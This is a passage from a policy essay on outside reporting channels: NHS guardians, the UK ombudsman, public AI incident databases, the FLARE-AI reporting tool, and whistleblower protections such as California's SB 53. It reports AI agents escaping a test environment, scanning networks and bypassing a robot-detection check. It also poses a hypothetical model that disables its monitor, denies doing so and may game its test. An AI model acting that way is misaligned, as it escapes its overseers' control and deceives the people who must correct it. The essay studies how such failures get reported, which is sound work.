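Guardians' calls for help are consistent with this. The national office took 184 support calls in its last year, and 37.2% came from guardians who wanted support in their role, often because leaders gave them little backing or too little protected time. Those roughly 70 calls came from a network of more than 1,500 people, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. A survey of guardians' wellbeing in Gowpen's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) also found that guardians get less support than they are supposed to.

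Hiring an outside firm as guardian, as some organisations do, would not remove this conflict. The hospital would still choose the firm and decide whether to renew its contract, much as companies do with their hotline contractors.

Until 2026 the main protection was the National Guardian's Office. It trained guardians, published their data, and reviewed places where speaking up seemed to be failing. It was independent of the hospitals, but its budget of about £1.65 million came from NHS England, which oversees the health service, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals. Senior people from both sat on its advisory board.

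### The end of the national office

In July 2025 Penny Dash, who had reviewed patient safety bodies for the government, recommended that hospitals and other providers take over the responsibilities of the National Guardian's Office. She reasoned that guardians were now established, so "the distinct role of National Guardian is no longer required" (quoted by the charity Patient Safety Learning). The office closed on June 30, 2026.

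Guardians remain, and the standard NHS contract still requires them. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* describes the changes to their support and oversight. NHS England now supports guardians and collects national data. The office's reviews have stopped, and its public register of guardians has closed. The CQC is meant to check trusts' speaking-up arrangements when it inspects their leadership.

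Guardians used to send their figures to the national office, but since April 2026 their employers have been responsible for submitting them. This is one of the smaller changes, but it matters for ownership because a hospital that would prefer fewer recorded cases of detriment now submits the figures itself. National collection from general practices and independent providers has been paused for 2026/27.

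Supporters of the closure had some good arguments. Many people NHS England consulted felt that the office's reviews had not had their intended impact. Some welcomed NHS England's extra authority, since a hospital may ignore a small office more easily than the organisation that oversees it. Others worried that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from a regulator. In a Health Service Journal article summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2026), experts warned of a "chilling effect" on staff. NHS England has promised to keep its confidential support for guardians suitably separate from its work on whistleblowers' disclosures.

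It is too early to know who was right. The staff survey score for speaking up fell to a five-year low in 2025, before the office closed. The closure itself cannot have caused that fall, although news of the coming closure may have contributed.

The episode does show how fragile an independent backstop is when another public body funds it and few people know it exists. The government had also planned to abolish Healthwatch England, the national body that speaks for patients. The health secretary dropped that plan in October 2026 after MPs from several parties objected, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026).

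### The national ombudsman and its queue

The UK's national ombudsman is much further from the hospitals. It was called the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman until October 1, 2026, when it became the Public Service Ombudsman with the same powers. The old name had led people to think it investigated members of Parliament. The change matters because an office that few people understand misses complaints it could have acted on.

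Patients normally have to complain to the hospital first and wait for its answer. By the time they reach the ombudsman, the error may be a year or more old. Most never get that far:

| Stage | Number in a year |
|---|---|
| Written complaints to the NHS | 256,777 |
| Complaints to the ombudsman, including those about government departments | More than 38,000 |
| Detailed investigations | 722 |
| Upheld or partly upheld, at about 60% | About 430 |

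The first two figures come from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Our strategy 2026 to 2031*. Local Government Lawyer's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman unveils new five-year strategy* reports that the office considered more than 43,000 complaints, a higher figure that may include some received the year before. Based on the lower figure, about one complaint in 90 ended in a detailed investigation that found fault.

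The ombudsman, Paula Sussex, cited the 60% rate to MPs as evidence that the office does not favour the organisations it investigates (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026)). PHSOtheFACTS, a group that scrutinises the office, replied that the rate applies to the 722 detailed investigations, which are fewer than 2% of all decisions (summarised in Beyond the Vote, *Letter from PHSOtheFACTS on the PHSO's oral evidence session on 24.3.26* (2026)).

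The critics are right that the figure is weaker evidence than Sussex took it to be. If caseworkers choose the most promising complaints for detailed investigation, a high rate of upheld cases mainly shows that they choose well. But the remaining 98% are not all failures, because the office can settle a complaint without a full investigation and some complaints concern matters outside its powers.

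The queue is a more serious problem. At the end of March 2026, 3,428 complaints were waiting for a caseworker, according to Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026). The office forecast that without action the queue would pass 5,500 in 2026–27 and people would wait more than 12 months. The number of complaints going to investigation had risen by 64% in three years, according to the office's funding request, summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026). The Treasury has since paid for more caseworkers, and the office hopes to have almost no queue by March 2027.

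AI is causing some of the extra work. Rebecca Hilsenrath, the office's chief executive, told MPs that AI helps people complain, which she welcomes. But she said that when a caseworker rejects a complaint, the complainant may use AI to send a 20-page challenge half an hour later, often citing irrelevant legislation. Anyone running a channel open to the public should now expect similar challenges.

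To cope, the office has begun to choose cases by their wider public value. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that it may accept a complaint in a quiet month and reject an identical one in a busy month. Choosing cases this way is reasonable if the aim is to find patterns, since ten accounts of the same failure may add little to the first three, but it is hard to defend to the people whose complaints are rejected.

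### What 99% compliance means

Sussex told the committee that organisations comply with about 99% of the office's recommendations, particularly in health. That seems very high compared with the 14% of NASA's alerts that led to a known repair.

Part of the explanation is that hospitals help write the recommendations, so they can usually carry them out. Sussex described "a lot of back and forth" until the office and the hospital agree on what the hospital must and can do. According to Hilsenrath, the organisation itself generally drives the recommendation. The office asks what the organisation will do to prevent a repeat, then asks six months later whether it has done it.

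A hospital can also comply without fixing the problem. If it misses a case of sepsis, promises to retrain its emergency staff and does so within six months, it has complied, even if the next patient with sepsis waits just as long. Hilsenrath wants the office to start asking whether a change has made a difference to the service, but told MPs that it cannot yet do this.

The office knew even less about whether its general guidance was being used. It had worked with the NHS to write standards for handling complaints, but told the committee it did not know how many trusts had adopted them because it had never asked. When the committee's chair urged it to ask, it agreed to survey the trusts (Beyond the Vote (2026)).

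The 99% figure still has some value. The ombudsman makes few findings, but each is backed by evidence, and someone follows up. The comparison with NASA suggests that an outside body gets more action per finding when it can investigate and follow up, but produces far fewer findings.

### Powers that shorten the distance

Guardians can act faster than the national ombudsman but are less independent. A guardian can hear about a danger the same afternoon and walk to the ward, but her employer decides how much time and support she gets. The ombudsman may not hear about it until a year later, though she can criticise any hospital in England without risking her job. Four powers can reduce the disadvantages of being outside the hospital.

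The right to enter nursing homes lets ombudsmen see what happens inside while still working for an outside body. They can hear from residents who would never call a state office, and see for themselves when call bells go unanswered. The equivalent for an AI reporting channel would be regular access to an agent's logs, even when nobody has complained. The fall in volunteer hours shows that a right of entry helps only to the extent that people have time to use it.

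NASA's short-lived system for veterans' hospitals had no access to patients' files. The UK ombudsman can compel documents and witnesses much as a court can, so a hospital has less room to dispute what happened. Using these powers takes time, which is one reason there were only 722 detailed investigations.

Confidentiality can also limit the use of records. A US nursing home ombudsman generally needs a resident's permission to read her file or reveal her identity. If she refuses because she fears retaliation from staff, the ombudsman may have to drop the problem or look for another way to raise it. An outside investigator could face the same constraint if an engineer on a team of four reported a dangerous AI agent, because acting on the report could reveal who made it.

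Replying to a report takes little effort, and most US companies did so when Soltes tested their hotlines. The ombudsman's six-month check also requires the organisation to say whether it did what it promised. A useful duty to reply would go further and require evidence that the danger had become less likely. An AI company, for example, could rerun the failed test and show the result to the channel's staff.

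If an organisation does not put an injustice right, the ombudsman can lay a special report before Parliament. Karl Banister, the deputy ombudsman, said this is rare because compliance is high, which he credited to the care the office puts into investigations (Beyond the Vote, 2026). The threat of publicity probably encourages compliance too.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, evidently took that threat seriously. The ombudsman had criticised how it followed up earlier recommendations about sexual abuse at two charities, and the commission tried to stop two special reports from reaching the House of Commons. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee found the commission in contempt of Parliament, and the commission's chair apologised "unreservedly", according to Civil Society's *Whistleblowers urge minister to retract ‘premature’ backing of commission leaders*.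 The ombudsman kept its power to publish because Parliament defended it. A non-profit that published an AI company's failures would have no comparable protection, and the company could respond by refusing it further access.

Publishing findings works best when the embarrassment of refusing a remedy outweighs its cost. The ombudsman recommended compensation for women born in the 1950s after finding that the government had communicated badly about a rise in their state pension age. The government refused to pay the compensation, which would have cost billions of pounds. Parliament had received the findings and newspapers had covered them for years, but in April 2026 the government's plan to avoid repeating the mistake was still a draft.

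## What public AI incident databases can learn from outside

Britain's health ombudsman can make a hospital hand over its records, but the editors of public AI incident databases can't make an AI company do the same. They mostly hear about an incident when everyone else does, but they can publish without the company's permission.

The best-known of these databases, the AI Incident Database, belongs to a small non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an incident, anonymously if they like. According to its *About* page, two people edit the incidents, and one of them, Daniel Atherton, has submitted 902. The numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), so more than half of the record probably came from him. In May 2024, when *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted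 657 incidents, his share was 23%.

AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) calls its repository an independent, open, public interest initiative. It had 905 entries in May 2024. The OECD's monitor works without submissions, using software to collect news stories about AI, group them into events and write the labels. Organisations report their own incidents under the scheme that MITRE (2024) launched with more than 15 companies. According to IT Brew (2024), an organisation that submits an incident gets access to anonymised data about everyone else's.

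| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MITRE's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Responsible AI Collaborative | AIAAIC | OECD | MITRE, a US non-profit |
| Support | Digital Safety Research Institute, grants, sponsors, donations | Has premium members | Member governments | MITRE's security research centre and its member companies |
| Source of reports | Mostly the press | Press and public submissions | News stories, collected automatically | Organisations with an incident of their own |
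| Check | Human editors | Human reviewers | AI-written labels | Trusted contributors only |
| Size | Numbered up to 1618 in July 2026 | 905 in May 2024 | About 19,288 in late November 2026 | Data go to contributors |
| After an entry | Editors add later reports and company responses | Readers can copy the data, except the data on harm, which only premium members see | Policymakers can search it and follow trends | Other contributors can adjust their defences |

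None of these owners can order anyone to fix a problem, or even to explain it. MITRE's scheme comes closest to getting reports from insiders, but most of those insiders are not the companies that train the most capable models. When MITRE (2026) announced in May that the parent project's current phase had ended, it thanked 16 organisations. They included banks, security firms, a hospital chain and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

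### What reaches the news

*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws. Five relied on public information such as news stories and research papers, and only one used anonymous reports. That one had 32 entries, while the AI Incident Database had more than 1,000. Using public information makes it easier to build a large database, but it limits the database to what has already been made public.

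A man who loses his savings to a deepfake of a television presenter may well tell a reporter. When an engineer sees an agent misbehave in a test, her contract usually stops her from doing the same, and there is no outside victim to report it. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton's team added between May and July 2026, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, 25 concerned political influence, and only 11 fell under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Gemini entered three companies' websites in May, but no editor could have added the incident to a database before Google disclosed it in September.

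Where editors look also affects what a database contains. At least 15 of those 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that fake videos around an election there led him to search the local press and then work backwards. His search preserved events that the international press had missed, but it also means that Kosovo's share of the database reflects where he chose to look. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

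The OECD's software does not depend on one person's curiosity, and it adds entries much faster. Its count rose from about 14,557 in late April 2026 to 19,288 seven months later, or nearly 700 a month, compared with about 50 a month at the AI Incident Database. But many of the additions are hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and the software applies that definition broadly. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) has entries for a bank executive's warning about job losses and for an argument over whether AI might crash the price of Bitcoin. However, a real near miss inside a laboratory gets no entry unless someone tells the press.

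Trends drawn from these databases need the same caution. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, while the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, and we can't tell from either whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use.

Public databases are still good at recording harm that happens in public and leaves a victim willing to talk, such as fraud, fake pornography and invented legal citations. Researchers can learn how these harms usually unfold from the hundreds of examples in the databases. The databases are weakest at recording failures inside AI companies.

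### One breach, two accounts

The Hugging Face breach is a fair test of what an outside record adds, because both the database entry and the developer's report are unusually detailed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) combines 12 sources with an editor's timeline that starts in early July, when the agents got past the limits of their test environment.

OpenAI's technical report starts two months earlier. By May 26, agents had reached the internet from inside a training environment, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the Artifactory outage in early July, responders took the software offline and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. The agents began getting out again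 the next day.

The June alarm is probably the most useful fact in either account for another company trying to avoid the same failure. Staff had the evidence and correctly identified the cause, but let the test continue. The entry's timeline omits the alarm, and its 12 sources include two of OpenAI's shorter posts but not the company's technical report. An editor could add both in an afternoon, but only OpenAI or someone who worked there could have told the editor about the alarm.

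The entry, in turn, contains things OpenAI's report could not or did not include. On September 25, a month after OpenAI published, researchers at the start-up Parse released their own reconstruction from traces the agents had left online. The editor's timeline now covers nearly a million shortened web links that the agents created for the attack, and an attempt to get past a robot-detection test with another AI model's help. OpenAI replied that Parse's findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. The entry also links to a New York Times article reporting that executives had ignored two employees who warned them about security months before. OpenAI's report covers technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a separate review.

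Neither account fully identifies the victims. OpenAI calls one affected service only "Organization 1". The database lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties, even though one of the linked articles is about a customer of a third company, Modal.

The OECD's automated entry is much less useful because its software put the breach and an unrelated copyright lawsuit over news articles under one headline. Only half of the entry would be relevant to someone counting security breaches or copyright disputes. This is a good argument for paying human editors, even if they are slow.

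### Sending one report to everyone who needs it

Press reports are a poor way to collect flaws that have not yet hurt anyone, so some researchers have tried to make direct reporting easier. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 channels run by AI companies, security bodies and databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 questions. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that the companies' channels existed.

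Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make shopping agents from three companies reveal a customer's address. She would currently have to find and fill in a form for each company, and perhaps for a security agency and a database, answering overlapping questions on each. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If she tells only one company, the other two may never learn of the flaw, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass such reports to competitors.

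FLARE-AI, which the team released as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, is meant to replace all those forms with one:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last sends her to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime.
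2. She fills in six required fields. Up to 30 are available, and the form shows only those that fit her earlier answers.
3. The system turns her answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read.
4. It suggests recipients based on the products she named, such as the three developers, a security agency and the AI Incident Database. She chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it herself.

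A coordinating body can then take over some of the work. According to Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT centre has long coordinated repairs to ordinary software, whoever receives a report can fix the flaw or arrange disclosure and repair among all the affected companies.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, MITRE, CERT and the OECD. The paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients, but according to Zhu and colleagues' announcement, the demonstration delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to take them. For the other recipients, the researcher gets a list of addresses and a file to send. Nobody has yet measured whether the system increases reporting, which the team leaves to future work.

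Even a complete version of FLARE-AI would deliver reports without tracking what companies do with them. It keeps no central copy of the reports, which is sensible because a store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves. But without copies, FLARE-AI can't be used to check whether three companies received the same warning and only one acted on it. Someone else would have to keep a list and follow up with the other two. Easy distribution also means one mistaken claim could reach a dozen security teams in a minute, and recipients may stop reading reports if that happens often.

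### Is independence worth much without access?

Matias and Zhang make the best case for outside reporting by looking beyond the large AI companies. By early 2026, they write, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded tools were for agents in unconstrained environments. When such an agent runs on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer has no logs, so the usual argument for a company channel fails. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the business that deploys the agent.

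They also argue that training by reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise this. If they are right, a developer's privileged access is somewhat less useful than it seems. Anthropic's diagnosis of its July break-ins, for example, relied partly on what Claude wrote in its reasoning. Outsiders can sometimes get records from a victim's server, as Parse did, and those records do not depend on the model's honesty.

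Sceptics reply that a public record obliges nobody to respond to it, and some of their best evidence comes from the founder of the AI Incident Database. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he always expected companies and governments to contribute their own incidents. After eight years, that shared system "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He blames fear of lawsuits more than indifference. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

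McGregor's advice to companies is a considerable retreat from the original plan. He wants them to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That would probably lead to more repairs inside each company than a public database does, but people outside would learn nothing more from it. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, where officials are already used to sharing information and the politics are easier. That seems realistic, but only about 7% of the database's recent additions are in the category that includes cybersecurity. Most of the chatbot cases involving suicide or violence, for example, would have to wait.

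I think the sceptics are right about closed models and mostly wrong about open ones. Only OpenAI could have revealed its June alarm. With an open model, the relevant logs may belong to a hospital or a small business that has never heard of any of these databases, so a well-known public channel could be the only realistic place to report. A channel that accepts such reports may still not receive them, so Matias and Zhang's proposal would need businesses that use AI agents, as well as the agents' developers, to have some reason to file.

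### What would make companies answer

A duty to reply would help most with incidents that are already public. A legislature could require a developer to respond within 30 days to a database entry about its system, stating whether the entry was accurate and what the company had changed. The AI Incident Database already has a place for company responses, and Incident 1604 has several, all voluntary. Much of the UK ombudsman's value comes from asking again after six months, and a legislature could give database editors a similar right to follow up.

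The duty would have to be narrow. Many entries concern scams in which nobody knows which model produced the fake voice or video, so there is no developer to ask. Many of the hazards the OECD lists are not events. Once an entry had legal consequences, companies would dispute it before publication, and two editors could not handle the correspondence. The replies would also need some protection in court, or lawyers would cut them to a sentence.

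Shared identifiers are a more modest and probably easier reform. When security researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, it gets a number in CVE, a common list that MITRE operates, and everyone uses that number. One of the Artifactory flaws from July has a CVE number, but the breach itself is Incident 1604 in one database and part of a copyright story in another. A common number would let readers match the developer's report to the outside findings and would stop researchers from counting one event twice. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only six data fields in common, so even merging two lists takes manual work.

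Numbering AI flaws is harder than numbering software bugs, though. A bug usually belongs to particular versions of one product, but Bieringer and colleagues point out that attacks on AI are generally independent of the model. If the same hidden text works against three companies' agents, it's unclear whether that counts as one flaw or three, or who has to fix it.

The agents could also carry identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company, with a trusted intermediary holding the name if privacy requires it. Hugging Face might then have learned before July 20 whose agent was in its systems. But the paper acknowledges that such labels work only if others recognise them, and that someone can strip identifying data from content. I would least expect a label on an agent that has escaped from a test and is using stolen credentials.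 The scheme would work better for the visa applications and the police tip, where Claude used ordinary public forms.

All of this needs staff, and the AI Incident Database is short of money. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a sudden rise in hosting costs after users transferred enough data in one month to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor doubts that philanthropic money suits routine maintenance and is looking for sponsors among firms that sell AI safety and compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database".

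The arrangement may be the only one available, but compliance firms do better when their customers worry about incidents, and some of those customers may be the companies in the entries. Nobody has shown that a sponsor has influenced an entry. Still, Matias and Zhang ask for strong standards on documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. The Collaborative could start to meet such standards by publishing what each sponsor pays and keeping sponsors out of decisions about individual incidents.

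Public money would remove that conflict but create another, since governments also use AI and appear in the database for wrongful arrests and military strikes. A government can also close a body it funds, as it did with England's National Guardian's Office. A grant fixed in law for several years, paid to an organisation that chooses its own editors, would be safer than an annual budget or a sponsorship that must be renewed. It would pay for someone to read the local press in countries besides Kosovo and to ask companies what they had repaired. Even with that grant, editors would not have learned about the alarm on June 27, because only people inside OpenAI could have reported it.

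## Whom AI company employees can tell about dangerous model behaviour

Some OpenAI employees knew about the June 27 alarm and could have told someone outside the company. They might have lost their jobs for it, depending on whom they told, where they worked and what they had reason to believe.

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples works on a safety team in San Francisco. She runs an internal test to see whether a new model will switch off the software that monitors it. In three of ten runs, the model does so and then denies it. Her manager has a patch that stops the behaviour in the test, and the company plans to release the model in two weeks. She suspects the patch has only taught the model to recognise the test.

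The model has hurt nobody, and the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 does not require a report either, because the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. So officials will hear about these test runs only if the company or an employee chooses to tell them.

| Whom she could tell | Who owns the channel | What protects her | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | The company | SB 53, if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic or the law was broken | Delay the release |
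| Anonymous internal channel | The company | Anonymity, if nobody works out who she is | Investigate |
| The board | The company | The same as for the internal channel | Overrule the managers |
| California's attorney general | The state | SB 53, on the same conditions | Refer the report, or sue over a violation |
| New York's attorney general | The state | An anonymous portal | Sue over a violation |
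| EU AI Office | The European Commission | An anonymous inbox, and EU law against retaliation | Demand information, test the model, impose fines |
| A US federal agency | The federal government | SB 53, on the same conditions | Depends on the agency |
| A lawyer or support group | The adviser | The adviser's duty or promise of secrecy | Advise her |
| A journalist | The news organisation | The journalist's promise of secrecy | Publish |

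### The right to warn

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

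In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

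The letter's signatories asked companies to set up an anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that once an adequate process existed, employees should use it before going public. SB 53, which California passed the following year, requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach the directors, and it protects some reports to officials. It does not create the independent organisation, which might have been the most useful recipient for technical questions such as whether a patch has fixed a model or only hidden the fault.

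### Telling the company

The engineer's manager could delay the release this afternoon, but he also chose the patch she doubts. If she objects and he retaliates, SB 53's whistleblower section (reproduced by FindLaw) protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the state's AI transparency rules or that its activities create a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger".

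Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that switches off its monitor fits the last of these well. The casualty threshold is harder to assess, because three bad runs out of ten let the engineer estimate how often the model disables its monitor, but not how many people it might injure.

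Her protection also depends on her job. SB 53 protects someone who reports catastrophic risk only if they are a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably qualifies, but a colleague on the product team who read the same logs might not, and a contractor who helped run the test would not. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that AI companies often use contractors for this kind of testing.

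The anonymous channel has a lower threshold, because an employee needs only to believe in good faith that the danger exists. The company must update her every month on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These requirements improve on the hotlines that Soltes tested, where callers had no right to updates. But the company could meet both deadlines and still release the model before sending her the first update.

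LawAI found that the lower threshold also leaves a gap. If an employee uses the channel in good faith and the company identifies and punishes her, she has a claim under SB 53 only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, has argued that a good-faith standard would simplify employee protections, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

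Anonymity can also weaken an employee's legal position. To win a retaliation case, she must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. If the company can plausibly deny knowing that she filed the report, it can also deny firing her for it. Writing to her manager under her own name gives up secrecy but creates the evidence she would need in court that the company knew.

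Directors have the authority to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. SB 53 sensibly keeps a report from any officer or director accused in it, but lets the company wait up to three months before showing the report to the others. The company's own staff also prepare what the others see. A requirement to send urgent reports to independent directors within a day or two would suit this case much better.

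### What companies publish and what their staff believe

OpenAI's speak-up policy has been public for longer than most. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version for vagueness and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. The January 2026 revision routes reports through the compliance team instead, describes protections in particular countries and links to the California attorney general's hotline. A report in The Information, quoted by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), found that OpenAI had fully or partly adopted eight of the 13 changes AIWI had recommended.

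AIWI is a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It rates companies on how openly they do so. AIWI says the ratings do not measure whether a reporting channel works, so a company could score well by publishing a poor policy.

In answers to a questionnaire reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause. These stated policies are encouraging, but US technology companies generally employ people at will, which means they can dismiss employees without giving a reason. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually gives employees no right they could enforce in court.

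There is little evidence on what staff think of these channels. *Call on AI Companies*, a post from AIWI's campaign, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Employees who have to ask how to report draw attention to themselves, a problem that a company could easily fix. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring developers either to display a notice of employees' rights at all times or to send one every year. The post does not give the number of insiders who held each view, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

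*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

The headline figure is easy to misread. It covers concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. It also includes anyone who had ever stayed silent, so it could be high even if most concerns get raised. And 72% of respondents said they would support a pause in AI capability work, so the poll may have attracted unusually worried people. The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful than the total. A confidential channel might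 reduce the fear of blacklisting, but an employee who has already lost her equity needs a court or a settlement to get it back.

An anonymous survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University may provide better data. It is for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. Respondents need not name their employer, and the survey includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI does not plan to compare companies, which may persuade more people to take part, but means the results will not show which company's channel works best.

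### State attorneys general

SB 53 lets the engineer go directly to California's attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, without reporting to her employer first. But LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The hotline usually refers calls to the appropriate authority, and in this case no authority is clearly responsible. The law also doesn't require the hotline to keep her identity confidential.

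The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not on SB 53's list of people whom employees may tell about a catastrophic risk. Incident reports therefore go to one state office and staff warnings to another, though an official in either might need both to recognise a pattern.

Critics have other complaints about SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. LawAI points out that on a literal reading, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report, whereas New York's existing law covers significant harm to a single person. California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, while other violations of SB 53 can bring fines of $1 million. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*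 argues that few workers can afford to come forward without a way to recover what they lose.

Much of the protection lies outside the catastrophic-risk clause. LawAI explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, and that SB 53 added many new legal requirements. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. If the engineer's company promised in its framework to fix this kind of behaviour before release, releasing the model with a cosmetic patch could break the law. She would then not need to show that 50 people were in danger to be protected for reporting it to the government.

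An employee's protection therefore depends partly on how specific her employer's promises are. Employees have little to report if their company has promised only "appropriate measures", but a good deal if it has published numerical limits. Publishing those limits also increases the company's legal risk.

SB 53's fine is small, but the law also helps employees in court. Once an employee shows that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can temporarily block the dismissal, and must consider its chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. She can also seek damages, and the judge can award her legal fees if she wins. The law gives real help to a safety engineer who meets its conditions, but she has to judge whether she does before she speaks. Despite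 its criticisms, Bloomberg Government's article rates California's law as the strongest in any state.

In September 2026 New York's attorney general urged AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints from anyone with relevant inside knowledge. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, the office wants information about how companies develop AI products, including conduct that may break state or federal law. It can act under laws on data security, privacy, hacking and fraud, and from January under the RAISE Act. The portal therefore accepts a wider range of complaints than the office can take to court. The engineer could use the portal from San Francisco, but New York's stronger protection against retaliation would probably not cover a job in California.

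### The AI Office's inbox

The EU's AI Office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of companies that provide general-purpose AI models can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also has a secure inbox where anonymous reporters can answer follow-up questions and check their report's progress. The inbox removes much of the usual disadvantage of anonymity, and it is the feature that made investigators trust anonymous reports in the experiment by Young and colleagues. The office's first deadline for replying is seven working days, and its last is three to six months.

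The AI Office has the most useful powers of any recipient outside the company for the engineer's problem, because it can demand documents and run its own tests on the model. But it wants reports of violations of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing this model in Europe with a bad patch might count as a violation. Before release, the company could argue that the Act does not yet apply; the same dispute arose over the Hugging Face breach. The engineer's report might therefore be legally strongest only after release, when it is too late to do the most good.

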